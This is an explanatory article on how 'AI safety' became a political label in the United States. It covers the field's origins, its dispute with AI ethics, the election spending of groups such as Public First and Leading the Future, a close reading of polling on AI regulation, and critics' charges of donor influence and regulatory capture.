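# "AI safety" as a political label: elections, media and public trust

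## What the "AI safety" label means and who uses it in politics

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The phrase began as the name of a research field that studies how AI systems go wrong, how people could misuse them, and whether their makers could lose control of the most capable ones. In American politics, it now also refers to groups that want binding rules on the companies building powerful AI, and that pay for advertisements and support candidates to get them. People and money move between the research field and these groups, but researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour may have no opinion on any race for Congress, and voters who want stricter rules may never have heard of the research.

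Observers disagree about what "AI safety" means in politics. Some see it as a demand that Republicans and Democrats share, while others see it as the name of a single camp with its own donors and enemies. Still others think anger at AI companies and their owners is replacing safety as the issue that moves voters.

### From research field to public warning

Much of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, the movement's leading thinkers had come to rank rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century by 2019. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The movement's most influential funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder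 Dustin Moskovitz. It was slow to take up AI safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, wrote a sharply critical post about the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation.

The field stayed small, and its work was hard for outsiders to find. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected AI safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to the field alone. They had to build on an older dataset and search the websites of 35 laboratories and of individual researchers. Much of the newest work appeared only as preprints or blog posts.

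Two short documents brought AI safety to a wider public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signers including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

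The organisers wanted to make the most severe risks of AI easier to discuss, more than they wanted any particular law. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice worries about these risks, and that a public list of names would show how many experts shared them. The sentence they signed did not oblige them to back a bill or a candidate, which is probably why company heads could sign alongside people who feared what those companies were building.

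### The quarrel with AI ethics

The March letter also started a dispute among people who all thought AI needed scrutiny. Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, mistreatment of workers and the concentration of power. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some of them objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and ignored damage the industry was already doing. An earlier version of their paper, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), describes "a nascent, identity-based conflict" between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. It describes the stereotype each held of the other and rebuts both.

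Both sides had grievances beyond their disagreement over risk estimates. People on the ethics side said that companies had fired colleagues for raising algorithmic harms and then invested heavily in safety research. They accused the safety community of elitism and of hijacking attention that regulators and funders should have given to present harms. Safety researchers complained that critics mocked them instead of engaging with their arguments. Critics had called their concerns pseudo-religious and dismissed large language models as "spicy autocorrect", and some had traced the whole subject to racism or eugenics.

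Even the names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" caused offence. Using "safety" to mean only the prevention of extinction implies that discrimination by an algorithm is not a safety matter for the person it harms. "Ethics" is misleading too, because some of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI belong to the camp that worries about the far future.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities had one large substantive disagreement, about how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. But both distrusted companies' commitment to responsible development, and both wanted to address competitive pressure and weak accountability. The evidence of hostility between them is mostly quotes and anecdotes, and Bristow and colleagues thought the media had exaggerated it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Ethics researchers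 concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, and safety researchers on anticipating risks from more capable systems, but both groups often discussed transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. These findings suggest that the quarrel was sharper than the difference in subject matter. People can evidently resent the other side in a dispute over AI while agreeing with it about many of the problems. In 2023, though, the two sides were groups of specialists, and neither aligned with a political party. The left and the right were each divided over whether to take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously.

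### The groups that spend on elections

By early 2026, journalists were using "AI safety" to describe one side in elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) set "AI safety advocates" against a "billionaire-backed" committee that wanted lighter regulation. Readers need three terms from American campaign law to follow that contest.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies or unions and spend them on elections, but may not give money to a candidate's campaign or coordinate its spending with one. When it buys an advertisement for or against a candidate, it reports the cost to the Federal Election Commission as an independent expenditure. It must also name its donors, which many advocacy nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s after their section of the tax code, do not have to do. *These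 Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (Urwin, 2026) uses the common term "dark money" for these nonprofits. If one of them gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing shows the nonprofit's name but not its donors' names.

Leading the Future is the largest fund on the industry's side. It launched in August 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Its main backers are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports rapid development, lighter regulation and, above all, pre-emption, a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, it also aims to punish lawmakers who push such state rules.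 *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the fund and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations by April 2026. It has a separate arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

**Public First** is its closest counterpart on the safety side. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it to help candidates of either party who support rules on AI. It consists of a central nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: Defending Our Values (for Republicans), Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and the bipartisan Public First PAC. The nonprofit said on 30 June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

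Its best-known donor is Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and accounts of the company's giving differ because the total changed. Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million on 12 February, in support of transparency requirements, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed first at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company also opposed pre-emption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards of its own. The total was still $20 million at the end of June, but on 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, bringing it to $40 million. The company said neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate, so the February headline about money for candidates was imprecise. A restricted gift may still free other donors' money for election spending. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported that July, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI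 regulation advocate super PAC*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself donated $1 million to a super PAC that promotes AI safeguards.

The remaining two groups came late and had different aims. **Guardrails Alliance**, a super PAC funded by employees of AI companies and two unions of teachers and academics, has the stated goal of making AI money "politically toxic". Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group put $1.2 million into its first general-election advertisements in October 2026, against two Republicans and one Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. By then, pressure from tech workers had also reached Leading the Future's donors. Curi reported that Brockman had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future.

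Tomorrow Together is openly Democratic. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy launched it in September 2026 with backing from Democratic donors. The group spent $4 million against four House Republicans (Raw Story, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*, 2026) and then $2.5 million against two Republican senators (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026). Its founders want voters to see Democrats as the party that will regulate AI. After the election, the group put $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI, which *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026) linked to the 2028 presidential race.

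Transformer, a publication that tracks AI campaign money, files all of these committees under two headings, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, thinks that the second heading hides a split. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides AI politics into six:

| Faction | What it wants or does | Part in the 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Fast development, one federal law in place of state laws | Leading the Future |
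| AI Safety | Binding rules on the leading laboratories, with support from both parties | Public First |
| AI Populists | Less power for AI companies and their owners | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |
| AI Ethics | Influences the policy debate | No election spending |
| MAGA Populists | Distrust large technology companies from the right | Voters who turned on data centres, and candidates whom both safety and industry groups courted |
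| Pragmatists | Shape the text of bills | No election spending |

The distinction between the second and third rows matters most here. Public First's donors think advanced AI could be catastrophic whoever owns it. The AI populists, in Gage's account, object to who controls the technology. Both want regulation, and calling both "pro-safety" makes them look like one movement with the same beliefs. The map is one analyst's sorting of organisations, donors and politicians, so it cannot show whether ordinary voters fall into these six groups or into distinct groups at all.

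### What would make it a political identity

A political identity is a sense of belonging to a political group that shapes how a person judges others, takes in information and votes. Most research on the subject concerns parties, but Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2020), in *Divided by the Vote*, studied an identity that formed around a single issue. After Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, many people began to think of themselves as Leavers or Remainers. The researchers argue that a shared opinion creates such a group only when people define themselves by it, much as they might by a religion or a party. They set three criteria for this kind of identity and required all three to be met.

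The first was identification with one's own side. In September 2017, 75 per cent of respondents called themselves a Leaver or a Remainer, about as many as named a party. The researchers measured the strength of this attachment with five statements, such as that criticism of one's side "feels like a personal insult". The second was differentiation, which meant seeing the other side as distinct from one's own and thinking worse of it. Leavers and Remainers each rated their own side as more honest and the other as more selfish, and on average only about a third would have been happy for their child to marry someone from the other side. The third was biased judgement. In January 2018, Leavers rated the economy's performance over the past year nearly three quarters of a point higher on a five-point scale than Remainers did, even after the researchers allowed for party. In an experiment with invented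 lodgers, people preferred those who had voted the same way they had.

For American politics, two electoral signs belong beside these three: partisan sorting, in which views on an issue come to line up with party, and voting on the issue. Neither is part of the Brexit definition. People can share an identity without sorting strongly by party, as Leavers did in early 2018, when only 35 per cent of them identified as Conservatives. Democrats and Republicans could also drift apart on AI simply by following their leaders, without anyone feeling loyal to a side on AI.

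| Part of the test | Would count as evidence | Would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | People call themselves supporters of AI safety and say "we" | Agreeing in a poll that AI needs rules |
| Differentiation | They think worse of people who disagree about AI | Distrusting an AI company |
| Biased judgement | They judge the same event or person differently depending on which side it helps | Weighing the evidence and disagreeing |
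| Partisan sorting | Views on AI move apart by party | Similar majorities in both parties |
| Voting on the issue | AI changes whom they vote for, or whether they vote | Naming AI as a worry |

This is a demanding standard. Hobolt and colleagues doubted that most issues could produce a divide like Brexit's, and thought that a national referendum, which pushed everyone to pick a side, had been necessary but not sufficient. Americans have had no such vote on AI. Still, an issue that few people prioritize can quickly become an identity. Fewer than one in ten Britons had named the European Union among the country's top two issues a year before the referendum, and "Leave" and "Remain" were new names for the sides.

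Strong opinions about AI are much more common than political identities based on them. A hypothetical school bus driver in Ohio, who votes Republican, sincerely tells a pollster that AI is moving far too fast and that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. But she has no word for people who agree with her. Her nephew wires data centres, and she is glad he has the work. She believes a news report that an AI company stopped a cyberattack as readily as a report that one caused a leak. Her Democratic neighbour shares nearly all her views on AI. In November, the driver votes on taxes and immigration, for a candidate whose position on AI she never looked up. The pollster is right to count her as a firm supporter of regulation, yet she meets none of the five parts of the test. That would start to change if she began to say "we" about the campaigners, felt a little ashamed of her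 nephew's job, and doubted the cyberattack story because it made an AI company look good.

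## The case that AI safety is a demand shared by both parties

Some campaigners for AI rules believe that most voters in both parties already want binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They argue that the cause therefore doesn't need to align with one political side, and that doing so would turn the other side against it. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, makes this case with surveys, while Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, the founders of Public First, make it through campaign spending.

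Raw Story took the headline *'Transcends party labels'* from Carson's description of the issue. On the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, he argued that AI, unlike electricity or the car, was deeply unpopular from the start, and that this had produced a rare alignment between sceptics in both parties. Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) reports that he expects worry about jobs and children's safety to push Congress to act. In a press release quoted by Axios, Stewart said that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues". Neither man's list includes losing control of AI, the fear that drove much of the original research field, so the demand shared by both parties may partly be for other things.

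Public First Action courts each party separately. In July 2026 it began a $15 million project to support Republican candidates, which Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described as an appeal to conservatives who want AI rules. Part of the money was for polling conservatives.

### The June 2026 poll

The fullest evidence for this view comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its main questions each asked respondents to choose between two policies. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including some to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. "No regulation" would leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users. A "ban" would outlaw systems more powerful than today's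 until research proved them safe.

Voters chose guardrails over no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and over a ban by 66 to 21. They chose a ban over no regulation by 63 to 17.

The institute also compared eight ways of asking about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The last column below comes from the full question wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

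| Question | For oversight | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for | Did the question include a case against? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% | No |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% | Yes |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% | Yes |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% | Yes |
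| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% | No |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% | Yes |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% | Yes |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% | Yes |

Agreement was even higher on three statements about control. Eighty-six per cent of respondents supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, including 88 per cent of Democrats, 86 per cent of independents and 83 per cent of Republicans. Eighty-four per cent agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

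The institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible" and gives the widest as 11 points, on export controls, which 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported. But that figure covers only the fifteen measures in the report's party chart. The parties differ by 12 points on two of the eight questions in the table, and by 17 points on the choice between a ban and no regulation (73 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans chose the ban). The institute also states in a heading that every oversight measure has more than 65 per cent support among Republicans, but only 49 per cent of them wanted to work with other countries on shared standards.

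Still, the gaps between the parties are small by the standards of American politics, and they don't all run in the same direction. With about 350 people in each party, a gap has to reach between seven and ten points before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so the five-point gap on the off switch may not reflect a real difference.

The question on pre-emption is harder to interpret than the report suggests. Only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI. The institute finds 70 per cent support for some state authority by adding the 50 per cent who would let states act until Congress passes a law to the 20 per cent who would let states set their own rules. But the 50 per cent could just as well accept a federal law that replaced the states' rules. The fight in Washington is largely about how strong such a law should be, which the question did not cover.

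### Why the data-centre ban lost 19 points

One pair of questions shows how much a result can depend on the alternative offered. When people chose between local data centres with no AI-specific rules and no new data centres at all, 57 per cent chose no new data centres. Only 38 per cent did when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, although the ban was worded the same way.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind. A question with two options shows which one a person prefers, not whether they like it. Someone who would most like a regulated data centre, then none, then an unregulated one will choose the ban in the first question but not in the second. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list about 1,007 answers to each question, so the same people answered both, and at least 19 in every 100 of them must have moved away from the ban. By the same logic,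 support for a ban on more powerful AI fell even further, from 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation to 21 per cent when it was guardrails, so a campaigner who quoted only the 63 per cent would badly mislead people.

In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, the institute interprets the result to mean that voters object more to a lack of rules than to data centres themselves. That is plausible, but the guardrails in this question included retraining and other help for workers, so the 19 points cannot all be attributed to AI safety. The same release describes "majority support" for the regulated data centre, but 47 per cent chose it when the alternative was a ban.

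### How much weight the poll can bear

The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions and ran the survey itself, and it is not neutral. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, it says that it educates people about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and it has a sister organisation that campaigns for legislation. The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. In 2023 it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. This is reassuring about the panel, but it doesn't test whether the wording affected the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

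The report says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the question behind the 78 to 8 result mentioned no drawbacks of guardrails. The alternative it offered was no regulation of AI systems at all, which few people in the industry defend in public. Company-led standards and light-touch oversight are closer to what the industry wants, and they drew 24 and 20 per cent. In the six questions that included an argument against oversight, support ranged from 59 to 71 per cent, which is probably the fairer range to quote.

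The questions must have created some of the opinions they recorded, because few people have a settled view on whether safety review should be voluntary, and most will still choose an answer when a pollster offers them two paragraphs. The institute did let people say they were not sure, and between 12 and 18 per cent did so on the eight oversight questions. Surveys with different designs also had similar results. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 1,000 adults picked from a list of policies in the same month. Only 8.7 per cent chose "do nothing", while 17.7 per cent chose to ban the use of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that 68 per cent of a nationally representative sample thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as in the spring. An academic survey, *Governing Artificial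 Intelligence* (2026), found that people put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public authority to self-regulation.

The general wish for more regulation looks real and fairly steady, but preferences among particular policies look less firm. The most popular idea in Verasight's list, with 39.9 per cent support, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans, which has little to do with preventing catastrophe. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres had risen 12 points in four months. One of the pollsters behind Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* said in June that attitudes to AI regulation "remain fluid".

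Support for a policy is weaker evidence of demand when it requires no sacrifice. People can endorse an off switch for AI without accepting higher prices, delayed medicine or the loss of a construction job. The best answer to this objection is an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. The question did include a trade-off, but one for the country rather than for the respondent's household. None of these polls shows what voters would give up for AI safety, which is more important for a candidate to know than whether they approve of it.

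### The argument for staying out of party politics

If a majority across both parties already supports AI safety, the main danger is that one party's voters will stop supporting it. People often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from their party, and there are early signs of this with AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany favored all four kinds of AI moderation it asked about more than other voters did, in line with what those parties' politicians were saying. This suggests that agreement could disappear quickly if one party's leaders decided that safety rules were the other party's cause, although the finding is a correlation and moderating what AI produces is not the same as preventing catastrophe.

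The LessWrong essay *AI safety can't afford a second cause* uses climate change as a warning. Climate campaigners had a universal message, but it did not stop the industries their solutions threatened from spending decades and billions making the issue look left-wing. Those solutions also resembled things the left already wanted, and activists then took up many other causes, which confirmed sceptics' suspicion that climate was part of a left-wing package. The essay concludes that bipartisanship is "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset. It accepts that regulating AI is political, and asks campaigners only to keep quiet about housing, the Middle East and everything else they do not need to win.

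Readers of the essay disputed this. One argued that people worried about AI should have joined the left, whose suspicion of commercial motives might have kept them from working for the AI companies now racing each other. Another doubted that opinion on climate had split so neatly along political lines, since prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are almost evenly divided on climate action.

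Leicht goes further in *Seductive Salience* and would keep frontier safety out of the headlines altogether. He thinks once an issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to whatever their voters are already angry about, and policy then follows the economy or the public mood. That may be tolerable for redistribution, which needs popular pressure to pass, but safety rules for advanced models need precision, and a badly drafted one could do harm. His example is the AI proposal from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he thinks fitted their long campaign against corporations better than it fitted the problem.

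Public First cannot follow this advice because it wants AI to be a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), and it pays for advertisements to make it one. An issue can be prominent in campaigns and still have support from both parties, at least for a while. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that two House Democrats and a Republican were launching a caucus on AI safety after a campaign with heavy AI-related spending. Cooperation will matter in the next Congress because Democrats will control both chambers and a Republican president will be able to veto their bills.

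### The comparison with gun control

Advocates of nonpartisanship cite gun control as their other warning. In 1977, members of the National Rifle Association who wanted to fight gun laws took over the organisation at its annual meeting in Cincinnati, and over the following decades the argument about guns shifted from crime to identity. Daniel Webster, who studies gun policy, thinks that treating the subject as a culture clash still hides measures that gun owners and both parties support.

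But polling on guns suggests that a bipartisan majority may not be enough to get Congress to act. The Conversation's *Americans prefer gun control but few prioritise it* cites a 2019 poll in which 93 per cent of Americans wanted universal background checks. They ranked the issue below others, so their agreement gave Congress little reason to act. Support for AI regulation had the same weakness in 2025, when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* noted that the public broadly supported strong regulation but ranked AI low among its concerns.

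Publicising majority support may not help much either. In experiments reported by ScienceBlog, researchers told gun owners and students how widely people supported gun-safety policies. The participants' attitudes shifted, but they were no more willing to sign a petition. In another study covered by ScienceBlog, conservatives who backed gun measures were as likely as other supporters to think their peers agreed with them, so fear of their peers' disapproval does not seem to be the obstacle.

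Gun control shows how little a broad, mild majority can achieve, but it is a poor guide to how hard opponents of AI safety rules will be to beat in elections. Millions of Americans own guns, and many see any restriction as a threat to a constitutional right. Polls collected by Stanford show that opinion divides more sharply when questions mention that right. AI companies have a great deal of money, but no comparable group of voters would feel that a safety test took something from them. The closest thing to a rights argument in the institute's poll, "the freedom to innovate", drew 17 per cent, although the alternative was keeping AI from America's enemies, which is hard to oppose.

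### A majority without an organisation

The main reply to the nonpartisan view is that politicians can safely ignore a majority that nobody has organised. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the polls with what governments did. In Britain, 89 per cent of people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and only 15 per cent think there is enough regulation now. In the United States, federal policy removed barriers for the industry while four in five Americans wanted rules. Schneier concludes in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that political solutions "start with organizing", and thinks candidates of either party could take up the cause.

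Carson and Stewart would mostly agree. Public First exists because they did not trust the majority to defend itself, and Carson promises that "no elected official will stand alone" in backing safeguards. They are betting that supporters can organise inside each party without forming a separate camp. Something like that has begun on the right. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that a coalition including the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026 on tougher AI rules. The coalition is courting parents, creators and workers, and attacks "the richest companies in history" in its launch video.

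Voters' priorities may also be changing. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named corruption or the cost of living. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the result does not separate fear of losing control of AI from anger about data centres being built nearby.

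## The case that AI safety has become the name of one political camp

Public First's founders want to win support inside both parties without becoming a political camp, but many of their opponents think they already are one. On this view, listeners can now roughly infer from a person's use of "AI safety" who their donors are, which AI company they favour and how they feel about President Trump, and a politician who uses the phrase takes on those associations.

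In *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (New York Magazine, 2026), John Herrman wrote that old debates among researchers and tech leaders were being pushed into an "inapt but mandatory American partisan frame". In that frame, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and perhaps Demis Hassabis stand for liberalism, while Elon Musk and perhaps Mark Zuckerberg stand for Trump's movement. Herrman thought the frame fitted badly because these men are all spending as much as they can raise and racing each other to build the same thing. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit works on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*) that policymakers now either "lean into" AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She blames the money going to both camps.

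### The critics' case

Critics point first to the small group of very rich donors who have funded much of the work on AI safety. Many of these donors come from the effective altruism movement. Some of its members are longtermists, who think that preventing catastrophes such as rogue AI should come before more immediate causes. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. By her count, such donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. She describes the result as a "top down" movement with no grassroots.

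*The $43 Billion Machine*, from the Bull Moose Project, a group that supports the administration's AI agenda, describes a wider network. It counts $5.9 billion already given by effective altruist donors and people close to Anthropic, and another $37.8 billion pledged. It says 99.8 per cent of their $611 million in political donations went to Democrats. It also accuses Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving of paying for fellowships that placed sympathetic staff in Senate offices, the State Department and the Department of War. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement's leaders of concealing that they cared about AI risk from the start, while recruiting donors with appeals about global poverty.

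Anthropic connects the donors to the campaign for regulation. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Anthropic was Public First Action's only publicly disclosed donor at the time, and that two Anthropic researchers were among six people who had given directly to the affiliated super PACs. Pirate Wires (2026) expects stock-market listings by the AI companies to free well over $100 billion for philanthropy. The critics therefore see a loop in which safety donors financed a company that now finances the campaign for safety rules, and whose shares will soon finance much more.

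They also think the rules themselves would do harm. One charge is regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Safety tests, incident reports and lawyers can cost a start-up nearly as much as they cost a large laboratory, so each new rule protects firms that are already big. Different rules in every state multiply the cost. A company that already runs such tests, as Anthropic does, loses least when the law requires them of everyone.

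David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made this charge in October 2025. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, which 404 Media reported had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

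Within a week the complaint had changed from unfair competition to party politics. *Anthropic* (Harbath, 2026) reports that on 20 October Sacks accused Anthropic of bringing in "backdoor Woke AI" rules through Democratic states and called it a "Resistance organization". He thought it was probably no coincidence that some of the biggest Democratic donors in tech had close ties to the company.

Leading the Future makes the remaining charges, that safety rules would slow useful technology and help China. In its launch statement, published in Albany CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation, delay AI's benefits or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with the people who support them. It spent heavily to defeat one of those people, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored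 his state's AI safety law. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's advocacy arm, Build American AI, told the New York Post that the safety network has "zero regard for the consequences", above all that America would fall behind in the AI race (quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*).

### How well the charges hold up

The critics are right about the basic funding pattern. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this spending created a supply of people to work in laboratories, think tanks and the federal government.

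The bigger numbers are much weaker evidence. About six-sevenths of the Bull Moose Project's $43 billion has not been given yet. The 99.8 per cent figure covers all the political giving of a group that includes LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman and Netflix's Reed Hastings, who have many reasons to support Democrats, so it shows that the donors are Democrats but not that they gave because of AI. The report also objects that the network is copying SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. All five have Republican governors, so this is better evidence for the bipartisan view than for the Bull Moose Project's own. The bait-and-switch charge may fit some of the movement's early organisers, but the movement's largest funder was slow to take up AI safety.

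Sacks went further and argued that the money had manufactured public distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Two countries with such different governments, media and economies could differ for many reasons. And if a billion dollars spent on warnings of extinction had caused the distrust, people should have come to fear extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". The Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. The industry also pays to persuade the public. According to the newsletter Obsolete, marketing agencies acting for Build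 American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat.

The capture charge is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic could sincerely believe in safety rules and still profit from them. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who denies that safety advocates warn of dangers to help AI companies, worries that many of them are "too cozy" with those companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. But whether safety rules crush small firms depends on how a law is written. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. And Leading the Future's main backers, who include OpenAI's president, are not struggling newcomers. Molly White, an independent researcher quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, thinks the political fight "really mirrors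 the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If she is right, the camps are real, but they divide along company lines more than party lines.

Anthropic has taken a harder line on China than the White House. Amodei compared the administration's decision to allow sales of advanced AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and his company restricts its own sales to firms under Chinese control. These details come from Harbath, who drafted her analysis with help from Anthropic's Claude, but they concern public positions that are easy to check. They make it difficult to present Anthropic as indifferent to whether safety rules would slow American companies enough to help Chinese ones, though they don't settle that question.

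The company also denied that it belonged to any resistance. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal that used Vice President JD Vance's words against Sacks (Fortune, 2025). Sacks's side could count Anthropic's opposition earlier that year to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as defiance of Trump. But by that standard nearly every Republican senator had defied him too, since the Senate voted the moratorium down by 99 to 1.

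### From "p(doom)" to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

People who feared catastrophe from AI never settled on a name. When "AI safety" began to cover things like offensive chatbots, some of them switched to "AI alignment", but companies soon adopted that term too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, then promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which companies were unlikely to adopt, but few people used it. Although researchers half-jokingly asked each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, the name that stuck, "doomer", came mainly from their opponents. Some of the people it described later used it themselves.

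At first, "doomer" was mostly an insult within the technology world, where it implied that someone was gloomy and understood progress poorly. Herrman writes that Amodei's optimistic 2024 essay on AI curing diseases and lifting billions out of poverty was partly a response to people who saw him as a doomer.

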